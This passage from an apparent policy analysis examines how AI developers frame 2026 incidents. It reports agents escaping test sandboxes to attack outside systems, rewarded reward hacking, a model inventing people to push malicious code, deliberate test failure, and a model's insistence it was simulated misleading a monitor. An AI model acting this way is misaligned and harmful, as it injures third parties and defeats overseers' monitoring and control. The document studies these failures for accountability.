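Elsewhere in the technical report, OpenAI described the incident as an "outlier scenario involving a rare and unexpected confluence of events". This is compatible with the claim that every frontier model has the fault, since a common tendency may do serious harm only in unusual circumstances. But these explanations attribute the incident to the whole field and to bad luck, neither of which has much to do with OpenAI's decisions. So it is worth checking how unexpected the events were. OpenAI named three: the test contained impossible tasks, the models kept working on them for a very long time, and messages from other agents drew the models away from their goals.

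ExploitGym had itself said that some of its tasks might be impossible. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, though an unsolved task is not necessarily impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. OpenAI did not say when it counted the unsolved tasks, but it needed only its own results, which it had before the incident.

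OpenAI had deliberately trained the research model to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. For the test, it also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow. The longer an agent reasoned, the more likely it was to find and use the message board.

Agents had been leaving messages for one another since May, and OpenAI staff had seen some of this activity later that month. So OpenAI had chosen one of the three causes, could have found another in its own results, and had already observed the third. The combination may still have been hard to predict. OpenAI called the attack the first known case of a group of automated agents mounting one without authorisation, so it is fair to call it unexpected, though that word describes the attack's scale much better than its causes.

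### The warnings and the rewarded cheating

OpenAI's agents had gone out of bounds several times before they reached Hugging Face, and its staff noticed more than once.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July security incident did not grasp the significance of this activity |
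| 27 June | An alert led responders to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using the message board | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
| 5 July | Agents had gained administrator control of the shared software service | Took the service offline, closed the known routes and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of credentials | Began stopping the tests, and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

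The agents were back on the internet on 8 July, a day after testing resumed. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the post that they "should have". Only the second is an admission that the company did something wrong. OpenAI also wrote in the post that the incident "should never have occurred".

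Teams can pass an alarm to one another without solving alignment. The responders on 27 June already knew about the message board, but the leaders in charge on 5 July were unaware of it. OpenAI accepted this and promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who may stop a test.

In OpenAI's account of training, the company's own conduct is harder to separate from the unsolved technical problem. OpenAI had asked one agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent got access to the hidden original, copied it and received a high score, so training reinforced this behavior. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time stamp, but the page offered no way to set one. The agent took over administrator rights in its environment to set it, and OpenAI's training rewarded that too. OpenAI later reviewed its records and found that such probing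 had become more common during a training run that helped produce the research model.

OpenAI had some good excuses for this. It wrote that it had patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it had observed, and that the scale of its training made it difficult to ensure every task could be solved as intended. It also noted that users often want an agent to find shortcuts, which makes cheating harder to distinguish from skill. Nobody has a method that reliably removes such cheating. But OpenAI found these cases by having a monitor read the reasoning its models had written during training, and it could have done much of this earlier. It might still have missed some cases, because it improved the monitor after the incident, when it knew what to look for.

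### The hundredfold drop

After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task while taking ExploitGym. It compared the same model in the bare setup it uses for testing research models and in the setup it gives to customers, which adds standing instructions to stay within bounds and a different harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. OpenAI wrote that the propensity to attack "can drop over 100x" under the customer setup.

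This number calls for caution. OpenAI published the ratio without the two rates behind it, and the word "can" suggests a favourable case. In one passage of the technical report, OpenAI called the experiments preliminary and named the setup of Codex, its coding product, but in another it named ChatGPT's setup.

Even if the hundredfold drop is accurate, the customer setup is a safeguard that leaves reward hacking unsolved. If 500 of every 1,000 runs attacked outside systems under the bare setup, five would still do so under the customer setup, and agents that share their discoveries may need only one success.

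If the figure is roughly right, it shows that OpenAI already had a precaution that would have prevented most of this behaviour, and used it for customers but not in its own most dangerous tests. OpenAI's reason was that it wanted to measure the most its models could do. That is a good reason to switch off the filters that block hacking requests, because they would have blocked the test itself. It is a weaker reason to leave out an instruction to stay within bounds, because an agent can attack its assigned target with full effort while obeying an instruction to leave everyone else alone. Such an instruction might make an agent more cautious and lower its score, but OpenAI gave no evidence that it does.

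That reason hardly applies to monitoring, since having a second model read an agent's reasoning doesn't make the agent less capable. Before July, OpenAI monitored many of its main training runs and most of its internal coding agents this way, but not these tests. It estimated that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That system benefited from hindsight, so the monitors OpenAI had in early July might have done worse.

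OpenAI listed the missing safeguards among the causes of the incident and did not use the unsolved problem to deny responsibility. Most of the evidence against it comes from its own publications. It also accepted delays to its work. It paused one stage of training for the models it planned to release, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and told responders to pause an experiment if they could not show within 30 minutes that a severe alert was false. But a legislator who heard only the sentences about "all current frontier LLMs" would not know that any of these precautions had been available.

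### The questions from Congress

Legislators asked mostly about such precautions. On 31 July, members of both parties on a House subcommittee requested a briefing in a letter published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). They were concerned about the escape, and also that OpenAI "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt this activity in real time".

Casar and his colleagues went further in the 23 questions they sent on 10 August, asking who had warned the company, whether anyone was monitoring the agents, and which safeguards its own rules required. One question concerned the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published policy on dangerous capabilities. According to Rep. Casar's office, OpenAI acknowledged in February 2026 that it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy, a model's ability to work independently for long periods. That month it released a model that it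 rated a high risk for cybersecurity. It left out the framework's prescribed safeguards against misalignment, on the grounds that the model lacked long-range autonomy.

If that description is accurate, OpenAI treated a gap in the science as a reason to take fewer precautions. A company that cannot measure a dangerous ability does not know whether its model has it. It would have been more cautious to apply the safeguards until OpenAI could find out.

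In its reply of 31 August, OpenAI mentioned its work on automated shutdown. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) notes that OpenAI had already described this work publicly, and that for now people still had to decide whether to stop a test. OpenAI did not provide the logs of the incident. It mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote but, according to Casar, did not describe or count them.

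Casar's list of nine unanswered matters shows that the difficulty of alignment explains little of this silence. He asked how many times models had reached the internet without permission, how many times in the past year an internally used model had exceeded its authorised limits, and whether monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. He also asked how OpenAI had classified the models under its framework, what instructions and scoring incentives it gave them, what became of the stolen credentials and data, and whether it had told any government agency. These questions concern records, so answering them did not require a research breakthrough, though OpenAI may have had legal or security reasons for not answering.

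The remaining two are different. OpenAI might be unable to say with confidence that it had found every unauthorised action. Casar also asked it to commit to guardrails that would guarantee no recurrence, which no company could honestly do while the problem is unsolved. OpenAI could have explained that to him and said what it could promise instead. According to Casar, its reply did not address this.

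Casar was also imprecise when he wrote that OpenAI let its evaluations continue after the alerts of both 27 June and 5 July. They did continue after the June alert, but in July OpenAI took the compromised service offline and made repairs before testing resumed two days later. The criticism that it resumed too soon does not depend on this detail.

He had a stronger complaint about the outside investigation. OpenAI had brought in Redwood Research and METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) states that the three investigators worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, and that OpenAI made no redactions important to their conclusions other than those they noted. The main limit was the period they could examine. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them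 to look only at 7 to 13 July, while Casar gives the period as 26 June to 13 July. Both periods exclude the May warnings, so the investigators could not independently check how OpenAI had handled them.

In September two senators took up the matter separately. Besides the questions about OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, Senator Blumenthal's office published questions about when OpenAI had learned of its agents' posts on the German website. Outside researchers had suggested that OpenAI knew by June and cut off access. Blumenthal also asked whether the company had rejected any recommendations from the board's safety committee, and argued for mandatory independent audits.

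His concern about Astra is about a central part of OpenAI's plan. The company had promised to rely more heavily on monitoring its models' written reasoning, but eight days after publishing that promise, it released a model it described as "less monitorable". OpenAI does require such monitoring whenever Astra-class models use tools. But if monitoring is what makes an unsolved problem tolerable, the company still has to explain why it released a model that is harder to monitor, and the unsolved problem does not explain that choice.

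Hawley accused OpenAI of redacting many important details and of being "reckless" in continuing its tests after it had detected rogue behaviour, according to Deccan Chronicle. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* notes that the evidence for the charge of recklessness came from OpenAI's own account. Hawley himself widened the inquiry beyond the hack, with plans to examine "growing allegations of the existential risk of new AI products", according to CyberScoop. He had reason to, since researchers at the companies were issuing such warnings that week. But companies can, with statements about the whole industry, more easily answer questions about the dangers of AI in general than questions about why on-call staff let a test run on 27 June.

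Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing on 30 September, a day before his deadline for OpenAI's answers. Altman was absent, and the senators heard from METR and Apollo Research instead. Apollo's Hobbhahn, who had no incident of his own to explain, admitted that nobody can reliably monitor unreadable reasoning and listed precautions that developers could take anyway. That made him a better witness on the state of the science than OpenAI would have been, but he could not testify in Altman's place about what OpenAI's staff knew in May or why they resumed testing in July.

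### Anthropic's account and its revision

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the test environment, had left the connection open. In the most elaborate case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it.

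Anthropic at first described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", rather than as an unsolved problem. It reasoned that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that everything they could reach was part of a simulation. It also contrasted itself with OpenAI, whose models had exploited a new flaw to escape, and stressed that it had found the incidents through a "proactive review". The review found break-ins that nobody had reported to Anthropic, but it began two days after OpenAI's disclosure and about three months after the earliest of the three incidents.

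A company that blames an open internet connection admits carelessness but can still say that its model is sound. If it instead blames a scientific problem that no company has solved, it admits a fault in its model but can say that it was as careful as anyone could be. Legislators need to examine both the model and the environment it ran in, because a company can use either explanation to draw attention away from the other.

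The members who wrote to Anthropic on 10 August observed that the company seemed to have inferred what the models believed from their written reasoning (Rep. Casar's office, 2026). Anthropic's own research had found that such reasoning often omits what drives a model's behaviour. The members asked whether the company had tested the stated belief in any other way, for instance by changing the evidence and running the model again.

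Anthropic's reply of 24 August mentioned follow-up experiments but not their results, according to Casar (2026). A week later, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security "as well as two alignment issues". Anthropic also admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

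Anthropic's September assessment finished reversing its earlier account. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and changed what it saw to make it more obvious that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions changed little, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. "We should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed," the company wrote. It also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It is unclear whether the letter from Congress prompted any of this work, but the members had asked for the right experiment a month before Anthropic published its results.

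Anthropic also said that one of its own decisions had probably made Mythos 5 worse. It had trained two versions of the model, one of which practised on deliberately impossible tasks and was rewarded only if it accepted failure and did not try to get round the obstacle. Anthropic had weak evidence that this practice made models lazier, and its staff found the version without it much more usable, so it released that one. The safety tests showed a slight decline that was within the normal range. Later, a version with more of this practice averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning (lower is better), against 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now calls leaving the practice out "a mistake stemming from imperfect information". The evidence at the time was thin, but the company had a partial remedy and chose not to use it because it wanted a more usable model.

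After this admission, Anthropic used the word "unsolved" more carefully than OpenAI had. It thought current training methods could probably deal with the specific faults behind its incidents. It called robustly aligning the extremely powerful models of the future "an unsolved technical challenge", and it also described finding every fault before release as unsolved. Its optimism about the specific faults may be premature. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, newer models still took a severely harmful action in roughly 30 percent of runs, down from about 80 percent. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the rate in real environments could be lower.

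Casar had objected that nobody outside Anthropic could check its assurance that the safeguards on its released models would have prevented the incidents. Anthropic's later tests partly support that assurance. Its filters for hacking requests would have stopped all three incidents, but they would also have stopped the exercise before it began. A separate safeguard that checks an agent's actions one by one would have caught two of the three. A monitor that reviews records afterwards would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model insisted in its written reasoning that it was in a simulation, and this misled the monitor too. When researchers removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the model's actions instead of one in a hundred.

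Anthropic gave METR broader access than OpenAI had. Their eight-week agreement could be extended, and it let METR see records from outside the period of the incidents and speak confidentially with staff. In August, neither company answered one of Casar's simplest questions, which was how often in the past year an internally used model had gone beyond its authorised limits. Answering it would take a lot of work, but a developer could do it. By September, Anthropic had searched about 481 million records for signs of internet access, and reported that it found no further case as serious as the four it had disclosed.

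## Whether every developer has the problem and whether none can solve it

In June 2025, Clark told Congress that models from every major AI lab resorted to blackmail in tests, but he left out the rates, which already existed. Anthropic had run a blackmail scenario on 16 models from several developers and published the results that month. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed an executive in 96 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. Anthropic had written the scenario so that the model had almost no other way to protect its goal. Such a test can show that many developers' models are capable of blackmail, but it tends to hide differences between them that a milder test might reveal.

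### Running the same test on different developers' models

Apollo Research had already found deception in several companies' models. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes how Meinke and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in six scenarios. The models deceived strategically, for instance by disabling oversight mechanisms or adding subtle errors to their work, although nobody had trained them to deceive.

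The 2026 paper concludes that deception is probably a property of capable language models in general. It counts five model families, but the five models came from only four developers, who all train in broadly similar ways. The result therefore doesn't show whether the fault comes from capability or from the industry's shared training methods. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI leans towards training. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) warns that the way developers now train agents can give them goals nobody intended, and can produce agents that knowingly break safety rules and hide it. If the panel is right, the fault may be universal only because every developer trains in much the same way.

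The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured cheating in these models. It asks a model to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated network and limits what the model may do. The model cheats if it takes a shortcut outside those limits. A second model reads the records and flags the breaches. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model in the analysis cheated some of the time.

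The cheating rates were fairly close together. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that AISI ran each model 475 times, and that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 percent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6 percent, GPT-5.5 in 11.4 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1 percent. Of these four models, GPT-5.4 cheated most often, in 67 runs, and Opus 4.7 least often, in 43. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 is 11 runs, which could easily be chance.

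These figures support the industry-wide claim better than anything company witnesses told Congress between 2023 and 2025. They are minimums, since the monitor may have missed some cheating. They don't measure deception, because AISI uses "cheating" without implying that a model meant to mislead anyone. Models often described what they had done as allowed, which may sometimes have been a misunderstanding. The cheating also varied greatly in seriousness. Some models looked for solutions online, while one, given a test that staff had accidentally made impossible, ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems.

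Other kinds of misbehaviour appear less reliably. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI lab, and confirmed no instance of it. A witness who tells legislators that all models have "the problem" should therefore say which problem, because the claim is well supported for cheating on hard tests but much less so for sabotage.

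### The replay of the Mythos 5 incident

UK AISI had its own incident in late July 2026, during a hacking exercise run with internet access on and the developers' filters against hacking off. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs, in which seven models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it tried to plant malicious code in a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer, who decides which changes the project accepts, refused.

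Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in one of its 35 runs, or 3 percent. The other five models did not misbehave, but they had only 44 runs between them, too few to show much about any one model. The runs also influenced one another, because one agent left accounts and instructions on the code-hosting site GitHub that later agents found and used.

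AISI therefore built a larger test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each challenge named the systems the model was allowed to attack and began with a summary of failed attempts. The researchers recorded whether the model targeted an outsider, such as the maintainer of a public software project, and how far it went, the last stage being an attempt to deliver malicious code. Another AI model, Claude Opus 5, simulated the internet's responses, so nobody was harmed.

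| Model | Developer | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it did not attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
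| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Six of the eight models tried to deliver malicious code at least once, so the behaviour is not limited to Mythos 5 or to Anthropic. But Mythos 5 did it about 60 times as often as Opus 5. With 500 runs of each model, that gap is too large to be due to chance.

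The zero for Opus 5.5 is more trustworthy than the zero for GPT-5.5. Opus 5.5 never built an attack, and the reasons in its reasoning were mostly that an attack would be out of scope or harmful. GPT-5.5 sometimes built and tested attacks, and when it went no further, the reasons were mostly practical obstacles, which a more capable model may overcome. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly explain why the rate rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and again to GPT-6 Astra. The figure for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, because 153 of its 200 runs ended early when they reached the limit on how much text the model can handle.

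All eight models came from two companies. For other developers, the comparable evidence is older or less systematic. It consists of the 2024 and 2025 tests of models that their makers have since replaced, and of incidents in 2026 that, as Järviniemi and colleagues note, also involved models from Meta and Google. It would be surprising if any developer had avoided the problem altogether, but the claim that every developer has it is supported only for those whose models have been tested.

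### What training has achieved

OpenAI and Apollo's 2025 attempt to train deception out of o3 and o4-mini worked well by its own measure. Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models* reports that o3 took covert actions in 13 percent of test runs before the training and 0.4 percent afterwards, while o4-mini fell from 8.7 to 0.3 percent. Both rates fell about thirtyfold, though rare but serious failures remained. The tests differed from the situations used in training, so the models had not simply memorized the right answers.

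Whether a failure rate of 0.4 percent is low enough depends on how often the model runs. In a million runs, a model with a 13 percent failure rate fails 130,000 times, and one with a 0.4 percent rate fails 4,000 times. A landlord who uses the model for a dozen repair requests a week would soon notice the improvement. A developer running 1,000 agents would still have a 98 percent chance of at least one failure, assuming each agent runs once and the runs are independent. A company can therefore truthfully say both that it has greatly reduced deception and that deception remains unsolved.

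A test designed to provoke covert actions probably overstates how often they occur in ordinary work. Anthropic's search of its own records gives some idea of how much the rate depends on which transcripts are counted. The search found four cases of models breaking into organisations' systems among 481 million transcripts, or about one in 120 million, but many of those transcripts had nothing to do with hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which the model might have had internet access. That search found three of the four break-ins, or one in 47,000.

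A more serious doubt about the 0.4 percent is that part of the improvement may disappear when the model does not think it is being tested. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that the models often recognised in their reasoning that they were in a test, and that the researchers showed this recognition itself lowered the rate of scheming. Recognising a test can also make a model perform worse on purpose. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a case in which o3 took a chemistry test with a hidden note saying that developers would delete high-scoring models. It worked out all the correct answers and then deliberately failed.

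Apollo itself has become less confident in tests that look only at what a model does. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026) argues that models' ability to tell a test from real use increasingly affects tests for deception, and that evaluators need white-box access, which lets them examine a model's inner workings. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by independent experts, found that some models can distinguish testing from deployment and change their behaviour accordingly.

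The newest models perform better, but the same difficulty remains. Opus 5.5 made no attempt to deliver malicious code in 300 runs of AISI's replay. That result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1 percent, or 10,000 failures in a million runs, by the statistical rule of thumb that divides three by the number of runs. The real uncertainty is greater, because the rule assumes independent runs and these were three runs of each of 100 scenarios. Anthropic's newer models also suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues would not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or awareness of the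 test explains it.

AISI's other experiment suggests where training falls short. Järviniemi and colleagues returned Mythos 5 to the point in the July incident just before it submitted the malicious code. They edited the summary of its earlier work, adding as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. After about four additions, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

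Six of the seven models in this comparison often continued attacks that they said, when asked, would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their actions. The researchers suggest that alignment training may carry over well to direct questions but badly to long, difficult tasks, though they did not know enough about how Anthropic trained Mythos 5 to check. If they are right, a developer's model can answer questions about ethics very well without the developer knowing how it will behave late in a long task.

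The evidence therefore supports the claim that nobody can reliably fix deception. No published method has been shown to bring the rate to zero and keep it there when the model doesn't know it is being tested. But companies sometimes have weaker support for this claim than they appear to. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards* summarises the report as finding that no combination of current methods eliminates failures entirely. That finding concerns invented facts, flawed code and misleading medical advice, though a witness could easily quote it as if it were about deception.

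### Why the differences between models matter

Suppose one supplier's repair agent records a plumber's visit that never happened for one request in three, and another supplier's agent does so for one in 300. Neither supplier has solved the problem. The state of the science explains why both agents make this error at all, but not why the first makes it a hundred times as often, since both suppliers faced the same problem. Explaining that difference requires looking at what the first supplier did.

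The same reasoning applies to AI developers. UK AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less, and inferred that the techniques used to train a model substantially shape how often it cheats. In the replay, Anthropic's models ranged from 0 to 60 percent and OpenAI's from 0 to 32 percent, so the differences within each company were as large as those between them. That makes it unwise to rank the companies, but it suggests that decisions about individual models matter a good deal. Anthropic has admitted to one such decision, which was to release the version of Mythos 5 that had not practiced accepting failure on impossible tasks.

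A company with a bad score can fairly reply that the score depends on the test. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at nearly the same rate in AISI's earlier study, yet only GPT-5.6 Sol tried to deliver malicious code in the replay. A company could make the two models look equally safe or quite different by choosing between these tests. This is a reason for an outsider to run several tests on every company's models, though the results of a single test still have some value.

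The other reply, that scores depend on what the model believes about its surroundings, is harder to answer. The test may overstate the danger if a model attacks because it believes its surroundings are fake and expects no real victim, and understate it if a model holds back because it suspects an alignment test. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, whereas Anthropic's newer models often suspected an alignment test. The true gap between Astra's 32 percent and Opus 5.5's zero could therefore be much narrower than it appears in the table.

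A model's mistaken belief that it is in a simulation only partly excuses its behaviour. In AISI's July incident, Mythos 5 was on the real internet and attacked a real maintainer while describing that person as simulated. Models also suspect they are in a simulation during everyday work. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.1 Sol, which Järviniemi and colleagues cite, gives a rate of 0.76 percent for such reasoning in internal use. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model believes it is in a simulation.

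Experiments that change only one part of a test avoid some of these difficulties. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) took the ten scenarios that had most provoked such attacks in early testing and added one line to the instructions, stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Attacks on outsiders fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. This is consistent with OpenAI's claim of a hundredfold drop under its customer setup, which also includes instructions to stay within bounds. The extra line might have made Astra more likely to treat the scenario as a test, as well as making the rules clearer, but it is easy to include. AISI had not thought such instructions clearly necessary for models with alignment training, and had left them out of its July exercise.

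Four attacks in 49 runs is still 8 percent, so the line in the instructions does not solve the problem either. Having a person answer the model's requests might have helped further, because that person could have refused them. On the same ten scenarios with the standard instructions, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82 percent of runs. Each time, it received an automatic message telling it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44 percent of runs it treated that message as permission.

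Differing rates are weaker evidence of what developers could have known in advance. The share of runs in which OpenAI's models tried to deliver malicious code rose from 0 to 7 to 32 percent over three models, and the company would presumably have kept it low if it could have set the rate at will. So a training choice can greatly change how a model behaves without the developer knowing beforehand in which direction. Not knowing is a fair defence of the choice until somebody measures the result. After that, the developer knows roughly how its model behaves when it decides whether to release it, what to let it do and who will watch it.

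Companies appear to handle those later decisions differently too. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* says the report warns about uneven risk management. Legislators have few direct comparisons, and most of the recent ones come from a single British institute. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI came close to agreeing to stress-test each other's public models, according to *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Without regular testing of that kind, a committee told that every model has the fault could ask the witness how often the company's own model showed it on a test also run on competitors' models, and how often the company's model recognised that it was being tested.

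## Why companies speak this way and what it does to their audience

Outsiders cannot observe why a company chooses a general statement over a particular number, as Clark did when he told Congress about blackmail, but they can work out what a company would say under each possible motive and compare that with what companies have said. The main possible motives are candour, legal and reputational caution, influence over the rules, and promotion.

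### Four explanations

The simplest explanation is that companies call the problem unsolved because it is. A legislator who believed that developers could switch deception off would write a law that no developer could obey, so companies arguably have a duty to correct that belief. Amodei's 2023 testimony fits this explanation, because he used the difficulty of control to argue for rules that might slow his own company. Clark has defended Anthropic similarly, saying that it takes part in policy debates "in a substantive, fact-forward way", according to The Decoder. But if companies speak this way out of candor, they should be as open about their own models as they are about other companies' models.

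Legal caution is a less flattering motive. If a tenant sues over a cold flat, the supplier of the repair agent would rather discuss the limits of science than the visit log it left unlocked. Its lawyers can stick to true statements and choose the one that makes the company look least negligent. Caution can also lead a company to publish warnings. Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, and American companies that do so must describe their material risks. An investor who has read that no developer can prevent a certain fault will find it harder to argue later that the company hid it.

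The companies' best answer to the charge that they speak cautiously is that they have admitted mistakes. OpenAI wrote that early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response to its agents' behaviour, and Anthropic called one of its own training decisions a mistake, although a lawyer concerned only with liability would probably have deleted both statements.

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made the best-known accusation about influence in October 2025. He said Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and was principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that harmed start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture is when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Sacks was responding to an essay in which Clark described himself as "deeply afraid" of AI's trajectory (Lee,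 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*).

The industry-wide claim would suit such a strategy. If every model has a dangerous fault, the rules must cover every developer. If nobody can fix the fault, the rules cannot require a fix, so they will probably require tests, reports and audits, which the largest companies already carry out. If these cost $5 million a year, a developer with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.01% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $10 million would spend 50%.

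Clark called the accusation "perplexing". The Decoder connects the dispute to Anthropic's support for SB 53, a California law on AI transparency. That law is a poor example of a burden on start-ups, because its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, according to Fortune (2026). PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports a milder version of it from experts and former government evaluators, who thought both companies were seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety protocols. These are informed opinions about motive, but nobody in that group could see the companies' internal deliberations.

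Promotion is the remaining explanation, since a company that calls its product too dangerous to release also tells customers how powerful it is. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking skills, and gave it to 12 launch partners so they could find weaknesses in their own software before criminals did. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that foreign governments and businesses were soon clamouring for access. Anthropic can reply that it gave up sales by withholding the model from everyone else.

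Companies' warnings about dangerous abilities are much easier to explain as promotion than their warnings about misalignment. Customers may pay more for a model that can find flaws nobody else has found, but few will pay more for one that lies to them. Saying that the whole industry has this problem is also bad advertising, since an advertiser wants its product to seem exceptional.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
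|---|---|---|
| Candour | The company publishes its own models' failure rates, and continues after disclosure has cost it something | It talks about the industry where its results are poor and about itself where they are good |
| Caution | It makes the industry-wide claim mainly after incidents, and leaves questions about its records unanswered | It admits avoidable mistakes that nobody else had discovered |
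| Influence | In private it lobbies for duties that it already meets and its rivals do not | It supports duties that would bind it more tightly than its rivals |
| Promotion | It stresses dangerous abilities and says little about unreliability | It publicises faults that make the product less useful |

One statement can serve several of these purposes. Clark's sentence about blackmail was true. It also made Anthropic's bad result look ordinary, and it led to a request for the kind of federal testing that Anthropic already took part in voluntarily.

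### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 went to a few trusted organisations. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as the most capable model it had evaluated on cyber tasks. It expected Fable 5 to perform about as well on those tasks as an older model, Opus 4.8, because the classifiers would pass such requests to Opus.

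Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a jailbreak, a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards. A jailbreak is a tool for human misuse rather than a sign of misalignment, but the argument that followed was about the same two factual claims. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Treasury secretary about the jailbreak on 11 June. Herrera and Nolan report that he also stressed his concern about the hacking abilities of every developer's most advanced models.

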